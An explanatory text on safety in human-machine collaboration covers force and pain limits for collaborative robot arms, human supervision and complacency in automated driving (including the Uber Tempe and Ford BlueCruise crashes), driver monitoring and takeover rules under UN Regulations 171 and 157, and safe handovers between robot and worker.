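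The main argument for basing limits on pain is that researchers can ask volunteers to stop at the first sign of pain but cannot ethically test how much force breaks a finger. Zanella and colleagues note that accurate data on mild injuries are largely unavailable, because existing estimates come mainly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. If pain starts before injury does, a limit based on pain is cautious. The Mainz results support this, since 12,047 measurements produced only 16 small bruises.

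However, the present limits are less strict than the objection assumes. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the values in ISO/TS 15066 and became unbearable only above them. Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people. For impacts, they used a pendulum and raised its speed in small steps until the blow hurt. They propose a limit of 110 N for an impact on the chest, where the standard allows 280 N. They propose 250 N for the back of the hand, close to the standard, and 390 N for the pad of the forefinger, well above it.

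At 110 N, the arm at the bench could approach the chest at only 0.25 m/s. But if the factor of three applies to the chest, injury begins at three times 110 N, or 330 N, which is close to the current limit of 280 N. Raising the chest limit to gain speed would therefore be hard to defend. A higher limit is much easier to defend for the fingers, which the arm is also more likely to hit.

### Differences between people

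A single table of limits cannot suit everyone. Geissler, Letzel and colleagues report in *Pressure pain thresholds* that men and manual labourers in the Mainz study had higher thresholds than other subjects. Behrens and colleagues found a difference between the sexes in many parts of the body. In their statistical model, men's threshold for a blunt impact on the breastbone is about 70% higher than women's. Their proposed limits assume a workforce that is 70% male, so a robot arm set to those limits would hurt a larger share of people on an all-female shift.

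Both studies excluded people in poor health, and DGUV cautions that the Mainz results do not readily apply to them. A worker with a bruised or arthritic hand could feel pain far below the limit.

The shape of the test plunger adds to the doubt. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, pressed square plungers of three sizes against the arms and hands of 11 men. Near the elbow, pain began at an average of 20 N with the 7 mm plunger, 64 N with the 14 mm one and 32 N with the 24 mm one. At every point tested, the men tolerated the most force from the middle size, which is the size used in Mainz. Lucas and colleagues cannot yet explain why the largest plunger hurt at a lower force than the middle one, since a broader surface should spread the load. With so few subjects the finding needs repeating, but if it holds, limits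 based on the 14 mm plunger may be too generous for other shapes.

Lower limits would protect more people but could slow the arm. Setting the limit for the index finger at the tenth percentile would lower it from 270 to 84 N/cm². Wherever pressure is the stricter limit, the arm would have to move at less than a third of its present speed. More experiments can show how many people a given limit protects, but they can't determine what that number should be.

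The model by Behrens and colleagues partly solves this problem because it can calculate limits for any mix of men and women. Employers can also account for factors the table leaves out. DGUV wants the operating instructions to help them consider the operator's state of health. This works only if workers are willing to disclose health problems, and those who fear losing their jobs may not be.

### The dispute over the word "cobot"

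Manufacturers sell arms designed for contact as collaborative robots, or cobots. Zanella and colleagues warn that believing such arms are safe by design can lead a company to neglect other protection. Like ISO's working group, the publishers of the US edition have dropped "collaborative robot" in favour of "collaborative application", according to Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025). DGUV similarly warned in 2017 that nobody can infer any safety characteristics from the name "lightweight robot".

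The word is still useful because it describes a real difference in equipment. An arm with low mass, rounded links and reliable force monitoring gives the integrator far more ways to limit contact force than a conventional industrial robot does, and buyers need some way to find one. Specialists still find the word convenient. Behrens and colleagues use it throughout, as does an IBF Solutions article by a member of ISO's robotics committee.

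The figures for the bench support the critics, though, because whether the arm passes at 1.0 m/s depends on what it carries and which part of the body it hits. "Equipped for force limiting" would be a more accurate label, since it describes only the arm, not the bench.

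## Human supervision of an automated system

Distance monitoring and force limiting protect the worker at the bench without requiring the worker to watch the robot arm. Many automated systems instead rely on **supervision**, in which the machine does the task and a person has a duty to watch it and step in when it errs. A familiar example is a car that steers itself while the driver watches the road.

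The usual argument for supervision has three premises:

1. The machine rarely fails.
2. When it does fail, something unexpected has usually happened, and people handle the unexpected better than machines do.
3. A person who watches the machine will notice the failure in time to act.

If all three premises are true, a person should watch the machine. Designers tend to argue for the first two and assume the third, but most of the evidence against supervision concerns the third. If the first premise is true, the third is less likely to be, because people watch a machine less carefully the more rarely it fails.

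### What people and machines do best

The first premise is hard to check because a supervised machine's record also depends on what its supervisor did. The ride-hailing company Uber used to test automated cars with a human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined their record in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Before the crash described below, the cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. The count leaves out every occasion when an operator braked or steered in time, so it is weak evidence that the cars would have driven carefully alone.

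In 1951, the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared the abilities of people and machines. In this comparison, known as **Fitts's list**, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from particular cases and using judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once. Some entries are out of date, since software now recognises many patterns better than people do.

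People are still good at improvising on the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars, steering themselves at night, hit stationary vehicles on motorways. In both cases, another driver had swerved around the same obstacle moments earlier, although one of these drivers then lost control and hit the barriers.

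Those two drivers were already paying attention to the road when they had to deal with a surprise. Monitoring an automated system for a rare failure takes a different skill. Fitts's report urged caution about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down. Watching a system that nearly always works is repetitive and dull, so by the logic of Fitts's list, it is a task better suited to a machine.

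### What automation leaves for the person

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens showed in 2000 that automation is a matter of degree. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent, which they described on a scale of ten **levels of automation**. At level 1, the person does everything. At level 5, the machine carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the machine carries it out. At level 10, the machine decides everything and ignores the person.

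The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for supervision. At level 5, the arm at the bench moves only after the worker approves each movement, so a distracted worker only holds up production. At level 6, the arm moves unless the worker objects, so the same distraction lets a dangerous movement go ahead.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with whatever the designers could not automate. They also ask the operator to check a machine that was chosen because it does the job better than the operator can. The operator's skills fade from lack of practice, even though taking over in an abnormal situation demands more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the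 greatest investment in training operators.

### Vigilance and complacency

Norman Mackworth studied the limits of attention in the 1940s because British radar operators were missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and over a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the **vigilance decrement**.

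**Automation complacency** is a related problem, in which people check a machine too little because it usually works. In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers also had to catch any faults that the system missed. They caught about 82% when the system's reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. When they only had to monitor the engines, they caught nearly all of them. At least over short periods, complacency seems to come largely from competing tasks, and the worker at the bench always has to fit the seals while monitoring the machine.

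The NTSB cites similar findings from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It concludes that the better an automated system is, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but weakened people's grasp of the situation and worsened their performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once machines chose actions rather than only analysing information. However, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator. Training and professional routines, which drivers lack, may protect such operators.

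A system can become safer even as its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose the arm at the bench leaves its path once in 1,000 shifts and a supervisor misses 20% of these failures. One failure then goes uncaught every 5,000 shifts. A better controller cuts failures to one in 10,000 shifts, but the supervisor, who now almost never sees one, misses 70%, so one goes uncaught about every 14,000 shifts. The bench is nearly three times as safe, even though the supervisor now reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 5. It would be a mistake to keep relying on the factor of 5, for example by removing a guard because somebody is watching.

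### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering organisation, sorts cars into six levels by how they divide the work of driving.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises throughout |
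| 3 | Drives itself under certain conditions | Resumes driving when the car issues a takeover request |
| 4 | Drives itself under certain conditions | Need not take over |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Need not take over |

The levels describe how the driver and the car divide the work, not how well the car drives. A level 2 car may go for hours without a mistake, but its driver must constantly watch for one despite many possible distractions, and the car may not warn the driver when it errs. Uber's test car was meant to become a level 4 vehicle, but its system was unfinished, so the operator had to supervise it as a level 2 driver would.

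### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s) along a lit, dry road. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and from a camera that filmed the operator.

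| Seconds before impact | System's classification | System's prediction or action | Operator's gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or moving along the next lane | Down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | Down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Down |
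| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system suppresses braking | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | System sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Road |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified the pedestrian as a person. Each time its classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object was steadily crossing the road. Uber also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though its operators regularly met such pedestrians and the company trained operators to look out for them.

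Once the system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay was supposed to give the operator time to take over, but the car gave no alert when it began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if its maximum permitted braking could prevent the collision entirely. That was not possible, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

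The operator began to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards. She had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the journey. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down at that spot, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data show no interaction. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time to prevent the crash.

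The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It lists as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and the pedestrian's crossing, which drugs may have affected. The NTSB describes long visual distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Complacency explains why an operator's attention might drift, but it explains less well why someone would stream television in a moving car, which the NTSB also calls a deliberate distraction.

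### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons: the radars of the two systems could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for prioritizing commands, so that both systems could run together.

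Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two operators. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second operator, which allowed it to run more cars, and gave the remaining operator a tablet for recording events. That operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or see them using a phone.

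Uber's working rules suited ordinary driving better than monitoring. Operators had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and they were required to take a break only after four and a half hours of driving. In Mackworth's experiment, attention had declined within the first hour. Uber's cameras could have revealed lapses in attention, but managers rarely checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. There is no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash before the crash.

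Uber settled with members of the pedestrian's family soon after the crash. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB's report does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of such reports as evidence in suits for damages.

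When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed a camera system that alerted both the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Many ordinary cars now have a similar system.

### How driver monitoring works

A **driver monitoring system** can check the driver's hands, eyes or both. The older method measures the small turning force that hands exert on the steering wheel, but a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message. A camera aimed at the driver's face gives more direct evidence of where the driver is looking. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), a draft test protocol from the European car safety rating programme, distinguishes two ways of looking away. In an "owl" movement, the head turns and the eyes follow. In a "lizard" movement, mainly the eyes move while the face still points forward,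 so a camera that tracks only the head can miss it.

The main international rule for approving level 2 cars is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). Its original version requires the car to check both the driver's hands and eyes above 10 km/h. If the driver takes their hands off the wheel, the car must signal within 5 seconds that they should put them back, or within 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver looks away, the longest permitted sequence is as follows.

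1. After 5 seconds, the car asks the driver to look at the road.
2. After another 3 seconds, it repeats the request more insistently, with a sound or vibration.
3. At most 5 seconds later, it tells the driver to take control.
4. At most 10 seconds after the more insistent request, it begins to bring itself to a safe stop.

A driver could therefore look away for 18 seconds before the car begins its safe stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers 180 m before the first request and 650 m before the stop begins. The sequence protects a driver who has fainted on an empty road much better than one who is reading a message when the traffic ahead stops.

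Another limit, acknowledged in the regulation's introduction, is that the technology cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Regulators are nevertheless allowing cars to do more. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a database of vehicle regulations, UN members have adopted amendments that cover manoeuvres started by the car and let some systems skip hands-on requests. In January 2026, a UN working party backed a further draft. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, explains that the draft would let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-free on motorways and with hands on the wheel elsewhere. ETSC objects that the driver would have to step in within a split second after long periods of passive watching. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway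 welcomed the draft's improved monitoring but worried that the new functions came too close to full automation.

### Two hands-free crashes

The cars in the two Ford crashes were using BlueCruise, a level 2 system that permits hands-free driving on mapped motorways and tracks the driver's gaze with a camera. The system warned the driver after 5 seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer.

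In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at nearly 75 mph hit a stationary car and killed the other car's driver. The NTSB found that the Ford driver had spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen, probably for navigation, in glances of no more than 1.6 seconds each. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study by Klauer and colleagues, which found that glances of over two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The Ford driver's glances were shorter, but together they left too little time to recognise the stationary car. The monitoring system rated the driver as attentive throughout those five seconds.

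Counting glances over a longer period would have helped identify the problem. Euro NCAP's current tests require a warning when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Regulation 171 also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances, but it does not specify how, and it lets a driver count as attentive again after as little as 0.2 seconds, the same minimum Ford used.

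In Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, killing both of their drivers. The Ford driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone, but the monitoring system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen. NTSB investigators later had someone sit in the same position in another Mach-E and hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Whether the phone was upright or sideways, the system classed looking at the phone as looking at the road. The test involved only one person in one car, but it shows that the system can make this error.

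Other safeguards were also weak. Above 65 mph, the cruise control deliberately ignored stationary vehicles to avoid braking for bridges and signs, but the owner's manual did not specifically mention this. Ford also would not have expected its automatic emergency braking to recognise the stationary cars in such conditions. Drivers could switch that braking off while using BlueCruise, and even the optional speed-limit function let them cruise at up to 20 mph over the limit. Regulation 171 does not allow drivers to set a standing margin over the limit.

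The NTSB recommended that Ford fix these weaknesses and that US regulators require better monitoring in all new level 2 cars. Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", according to Fortune's *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (2026). Changes to the software may not be enough. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the crashes would have happened even with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise, Shepardson reported.

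### Whether monitoring helps

Recent studies of everyday driving suggest that warnings correct drivers without changing their habits much. The NTSB cites Mueller and colleagues (2025), who found that drivers using a level 2 system that required hands on the wheel received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer, because the newer one could steer for longer without interruption. As the complacency research predicts, drivers were less attentive with the more capable system.

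Neither finding shows how many crashes monitoring prevents. Researchers would need to compare crash rates for similar cars with and without it, and US data are too incomplete for that. By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports of level 2 crashes with the US regulator, about 85% of the total. Tesla's cars report most of their crashes automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum. The incomplete data also make it hard to tell whether supervised cars are safer than ordinary ones, whose drivers also use their phones.

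A promising alternative is to keep the driver involved in the task. The NTSB cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), who found that drivers stayed more engaged when the car let them share the steering, even though it then kept less precisely to the centre of the lane. This works only with hands on the wheel, so it is incompatible with the hands-free feature Ford was selling. Fortune describes a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed, although the owner's manual requires drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times.

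### What a supervisor can fairly answer for

Under the consistency rule, nobody should bear more responsibility than their authority and ability allow. Drivers usually have enough authority, because they can brake or steer at any moment. Their ability depends on the task. They can put the phone away, stay sober and look up when a warning sounds, so it is fair to hold them responsible for doing so. The operator in Tempe, for example, could have left the television show off. But few people can remain ready for hours to correct a machine that almost never needs it, and requiring them to do so does not make them able to.

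The introduction to Regulation 171 acknowledges that drivers supervise less as the system gets better, yet the regulation leaves them responsible for control of the vehicle. A level 2 car may therefore break the consistency rule more seriously the better it drives, because the driver's ability falls while their responsibility stays the same.

A manufacturer's duty can exist alongside the driver's, although manufacturers can reply that drivers choose to use these systems and might become even less careful if told that someone else is also responsible. Uber had months to reconsider its decisions to delay the braking, remove the second operator and leave the camera footage unwatched, while the operator had a few seconds to react. Ford likewise had time to decide what would reset its warning timer. Much of the responsibility for foreseeable inattention should therefore lie with the companies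 that design these systems, although in Tempe prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. In 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving a distracted driver.

An employer who wants a person to check the arm at the bench can have a technician watch the first 20 cycles after every change of program or gripper, with the arm at 0.25 m/s, nobody else within reach and a hand on the stop button. People can do this job well because faults are more likely then, it takes only a few minutes, and the technician has nothing else to do. For the rest of the shift, the scanner and the force limits should provide the protection, because they do not depend on anyone staying alert.

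## Handing control and objects between machine and person

In a **handover of control**, a machine signals that a person must take over a running task, or the person deliberately passes the task to the machine. Unlike a supervisor, who has to notice the machine's errors without help, the person may be free to do something else until the signal comes, such as watching a film in a self-driving car. They then have to return to the task at short notice.

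A handover to a person has five steps, and different parties are responsible for them.

| Step | Who performs it in an automated car | Who must make sure it can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the limit | Car | Manufacturer |
| Warn | Car | Manufacturer |
| Regain awareness | Driver | Driver, by staying awake and in the seat; manufacturer, by allowing enough time |
| Take the controls | Driver | Driver and manufacturer, as above |
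| Confirm the transfer | Car | Manufacturer |

Under the consistency rule, a driver who has heard the warning but does not yet know what is happening should not be responsible for driving, because they are not yet able to do it. The machine therefore has to keep driving until the last step of the handover.

### The takeover request in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets out how regulators approve automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane without supervision. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. It originally capped speed at 60 km/h, but the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

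According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, an automated lane keeping system performs the driving task "instead of the driver" while it is active. Level 2 assistance, by contrast, leaves the driver responsible for control throughout.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". Before a known event, such as the motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. For roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

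1. The car displays a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It also switches off any film or other entertainment on its built-in screens.
2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning more insistent. The warning must now include a vibration or similar physical signal, unless the car is standing still.
3. The car keeps driving throughout. It may slow down but may not stop unless the situation requires it.
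4. If the driver has not taken over, the car starts bringing itself to a fallback state, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. After a severe failure, it may start at once.

A car at 130 km/h covers 361 m in the ten seconds a driver has to respond to a takeover request. The regulation requires its sensors to cover only the first 150 m of road ahead, and the car would reach an obstacle at that distance in about 4 seconds. A takeover request therefore cannot protect anyone from an obstacle that the sensors detect late. The car has to brake by itself, as the regulation requires when a collision is imminent. Uber's test car in Tempe instead held back its brakes for one second to give the operator time to act.

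### Checking that the driver is available

The car must also check that somebody is there to take over. If the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car issues a takeover request. It also looks for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking, deliberate movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the driver does nothing for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

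Suppose a driver falls asleep in a car approved under Regulation 157, just after the car has detected both signs that the driver is available. The car may take 30 seconds to class the driver as unavailable and 15 more to issue the request to take over. It must then wait at least another 10 seconds before starting its fallback. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost 2 km in those 55 seconds. A level 2 car has to begin its safe stop within 18 seconds of the driver looking away. The longer delay is defensible only because the Regulation 157 car is supposed to drive safely without the driver.

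During a takeover request, a car's automated driving system switches off if the driver both holds the wheel and appears attentive, for example by looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. A driver holding the wheel can also override the system by steering, braking or accelerating. These checks prevent an accidental nudge from ending the automation, but they cannot establish whether the driver understands the reason for the request.

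After the handover, the car must not switch automatically to a lower level of assistance that continues to steer or control the speed. This rule keeps drivers from misjudging how much of the driving the car is still doing. The car also records each activation, takeover request and handover, with the reason and a time accurate to one second, so investigators should usually be able to establish whether the driver or the system was in control at the time of a crash. But at top speed the car travels 36 m in one second, so the record may not be precise enough if the handover and the crash almost coincided.

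The driver can hand control to the car only by a deliberate action, and only if they are belted in and available, the road and weather are suitable, and the system and recorder work. The conditions are stricter in this direction because the handover is not urgent and the car can reject it.

### The planned regulation for automated driving

Regulation 157 may soon cover fewer systems. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the resulting draft regulation, so it is still pending in December 2026. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object. Under a companion change described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of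 amendments* (2026), Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane keeping systems approved under the new rules.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. It defined takeover time as the interval between a takeover request or critical event and the driver's first intervention, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

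Comparisons within the same experiment show what makes drivers faster or slower.

| Difference between conditions | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without another task | +1.19 s |
| Longer time allowance | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |
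| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s |

The figures for closed eyes, type of signal and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. There is more evidence for the effect of a handheld device. That effect shows a gap in Regulation 157, which requires the car to switch off its own screens, a step that does not affect the driver's phone.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, so a short takeover time may reflect urgency more than ability. Practice also makes takeovers look better in experiments than they are in everyday driving, because participants who take over several times in an hour are readier than someone whose car has not needed help for months. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

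The average is a poor basis for a time limit. Martens and Zhang, two members of the team, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers could have taken much longer than these means suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. In one experiment with older drivers who had been reading, the mean was 4.33 seconds and the standard deviation 1.84. If these times follow a log-normal distribution, as data with a long tail of slow responses often do, about one driver in 12 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 80 more than 10.

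### From touching the wheel to driving well

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers use "takeover" for two events. Some measure takeover time until the driver's hands return to the wheel, and others measure it until the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. The time to reach the wheel hardly changes between situations, probably because it is largely a reflex, while the time to the first deliberate input depends much more on what the driver has to work out.

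A deliberate input starts manual driving, but the driver still has to steady the car and deal with whatever caused the takeover request. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment that compared intervals of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds between the takeover and the system's limit. Four seconds was the shortest interval that met the experimenters' target for collisions.

Researchers often test an allowance of 7 seconds, but some of the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers were still poorly aware of the situation after that time. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues compared ten recommendations with the corresponding takeover times. They calculated that drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, which left an average buffer of 6 seconds to understand the situation and steer or brake smoothly before the car reached its limit.

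These averages add up to 8.65 seconds, so the 10 seconds in Regulation 157 seem reasonable for a typical driver in a simple situation, but less so for someone slow to respond in heavy traffic. However, drivers may treat a much earlier request as a false alarm and ignore it.

Liang and colleagues suggest adapting the time allowed for a takeover by predicting how long the particular driver will need and adding a buffer. This could work well for a motorway exit, because the distance is known and the car can issue the request earlier if the driver is reading. It would help much less with debris on the road, because the car cannot issue a request until it detects the debris.

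Researchers also disagree about what makes a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover quality. One is the smallest time to collision during the manoeuvre, and a larger value normally means a safer takeover. But a driver can achieve a larger value by braking violently, which is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind. The evidence that people can usually touch the controls within a few seconds is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular time limit for safe driving.

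### Hand guiding and the enabling device

In a factory, a worker can take control of a robot arm by **hand guiding**, or leading it by a handle near its tool. At the bench, the worker might do this to position an unusually large housing or to teach the arm a new path. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 adds hand-guided control and monitored standstill to its vocabulary. The arm should be in a monitored standstill before the worker takes the handle and after they let go.

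While guiding the arm, the worker holds an **enabling device**, a switch that permits movement but does not cause it. The usual type has three positions.

| Position | What the hand does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases the switch | The arm stops |
| 2 | Holds the switch halfway | The arm may follow the worker's hand |
| 3 | Squeezes hard | The arm stops |

The worker consents to the arm's movement for as long as they hold the switch in its middle position. Someone who faints, trips or walks away lets go of the switch. Someone who gets a shock may clench their fist instead, and with a two-position switch the arm would keep moving. A designer cannot predict whether a frightened person will let go or clench, so both have to stop the arm.

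When a worker squeezes the switch fully and then relaxes their hand, the switch passes back through the middle position. The device must not permit movement again there, because relaxing is not a new decision to continue. The worker has to release the switch completely and press it halfway again.

Given the reaction and braking times above, if the arm at the bench is moving at 0.25 m/s when the worker releases the switch, it travels about 6 cm before it stops. At 1.0 m/s, it would travel 25 cm, so the enabling device also needs a monitored speed limit. The device mainly protects the person holding it. A colleague who leans in from the other side has no switch, and the worker may not notice them in time to release the switch.

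The worker first has to know that the arm is in the right mode. **Mode selection** determines whether the arm follows its program, the worker's hand or a technician's control panel. A key or password usually restricts who can change the mode, and a display shows which one is active. Changing the mode must not by itself start the arm, and only one control station should be able to command it at a time. Otherwise, a worker could take the handle, expecting the arm to follow, while a colleague starts the program from a computer.

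Hand guiding satisfies the consistency rule better than most handovers to a driver. The worker chooses when to take over, is already watching the arm, and can stop it by opening or closing a hand. It therefore seems fair to hold the worker responsible for where they lead the arm, provided the integrator has limited its speed and made sure the switch works.

### Passing a housing from gripper to hand

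The arm at the bench also hands housings to the worker. The gripper must hold each housing until the worker has it, then let go. People hand things to each other so easily that they rarely notice how they coordinate it.

In a sensible division of the work, the giver is responsible for keeping the object safe and the receiver for completing the handover, so the giver should not let go merely because the receiver has touched the object.

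A robot can follow the same principle by measuring the load. Suppose the housing has a mass of 0.5 kg and so weighs 4.9 N, and the gripper holds it between two rubber pads with a friction coefficient of 0.5. Each pad must press with at least 4.9 N for the friction from both pads to carry the weight (2 × 0.5 × 4.9 N = 4.9 N). Once the worker carries half the weight, 2.45 N per pad is enough. The transfer could work as follows.

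1. The arm brings the housing to the handover point and enters a monitored standstill.
2. A force sensor in the wrist measures the weight of the housing.
3. As the worker takes hold and lifts, the measured load falls and the gripper loosens in proportion, keeping a small margin.
4. When the load has stayed near zero for a set time, the gripper opens fully.
5. The arm withdraws slowly, in case the worker's fingers are still between the pads.

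The arm stands still so that its motion doesn't distort the measurement. If it were accelerating downwards at 2 m/s², the sensor would read 1 N less than the housing's true weight, even though nobody had touched it. A bump from the worker's sleeve could have a similar effect, so the load has to stay low for a moment before the gripper opens.

Either side can still make a mistake.

| Mistake | Likely result | Possible safeguard |
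|---|---|---|
| The gripper opens before the worker has hold | The housing falls 5 cm in 0.1 s and 44 cm in 0.3 s | Combine the load measurement with touch sensors in the pads |
| The gripper holds on too long | The worker pulls, and a hand may slip along the edge or jerk back | Release on a steady pull as well as on a lift |
| The worker lets go too early | The load on the gripper rises again | Loosen gradually, so that the gripper can tighten in time |
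| The worker reaches in while the arm is moving | The arm touches the hand | Limit speed and force throughout the approach |

It is usually safer for the gripper to let go too late than too early, because a delay does less harm than a metal housing falling on someone's foot. For the same reason, the gripper should stay closed if its power fails. But if a finger gets caught between the housing and a pad, someone must be able to open the gripper at once, even if the housing falls.

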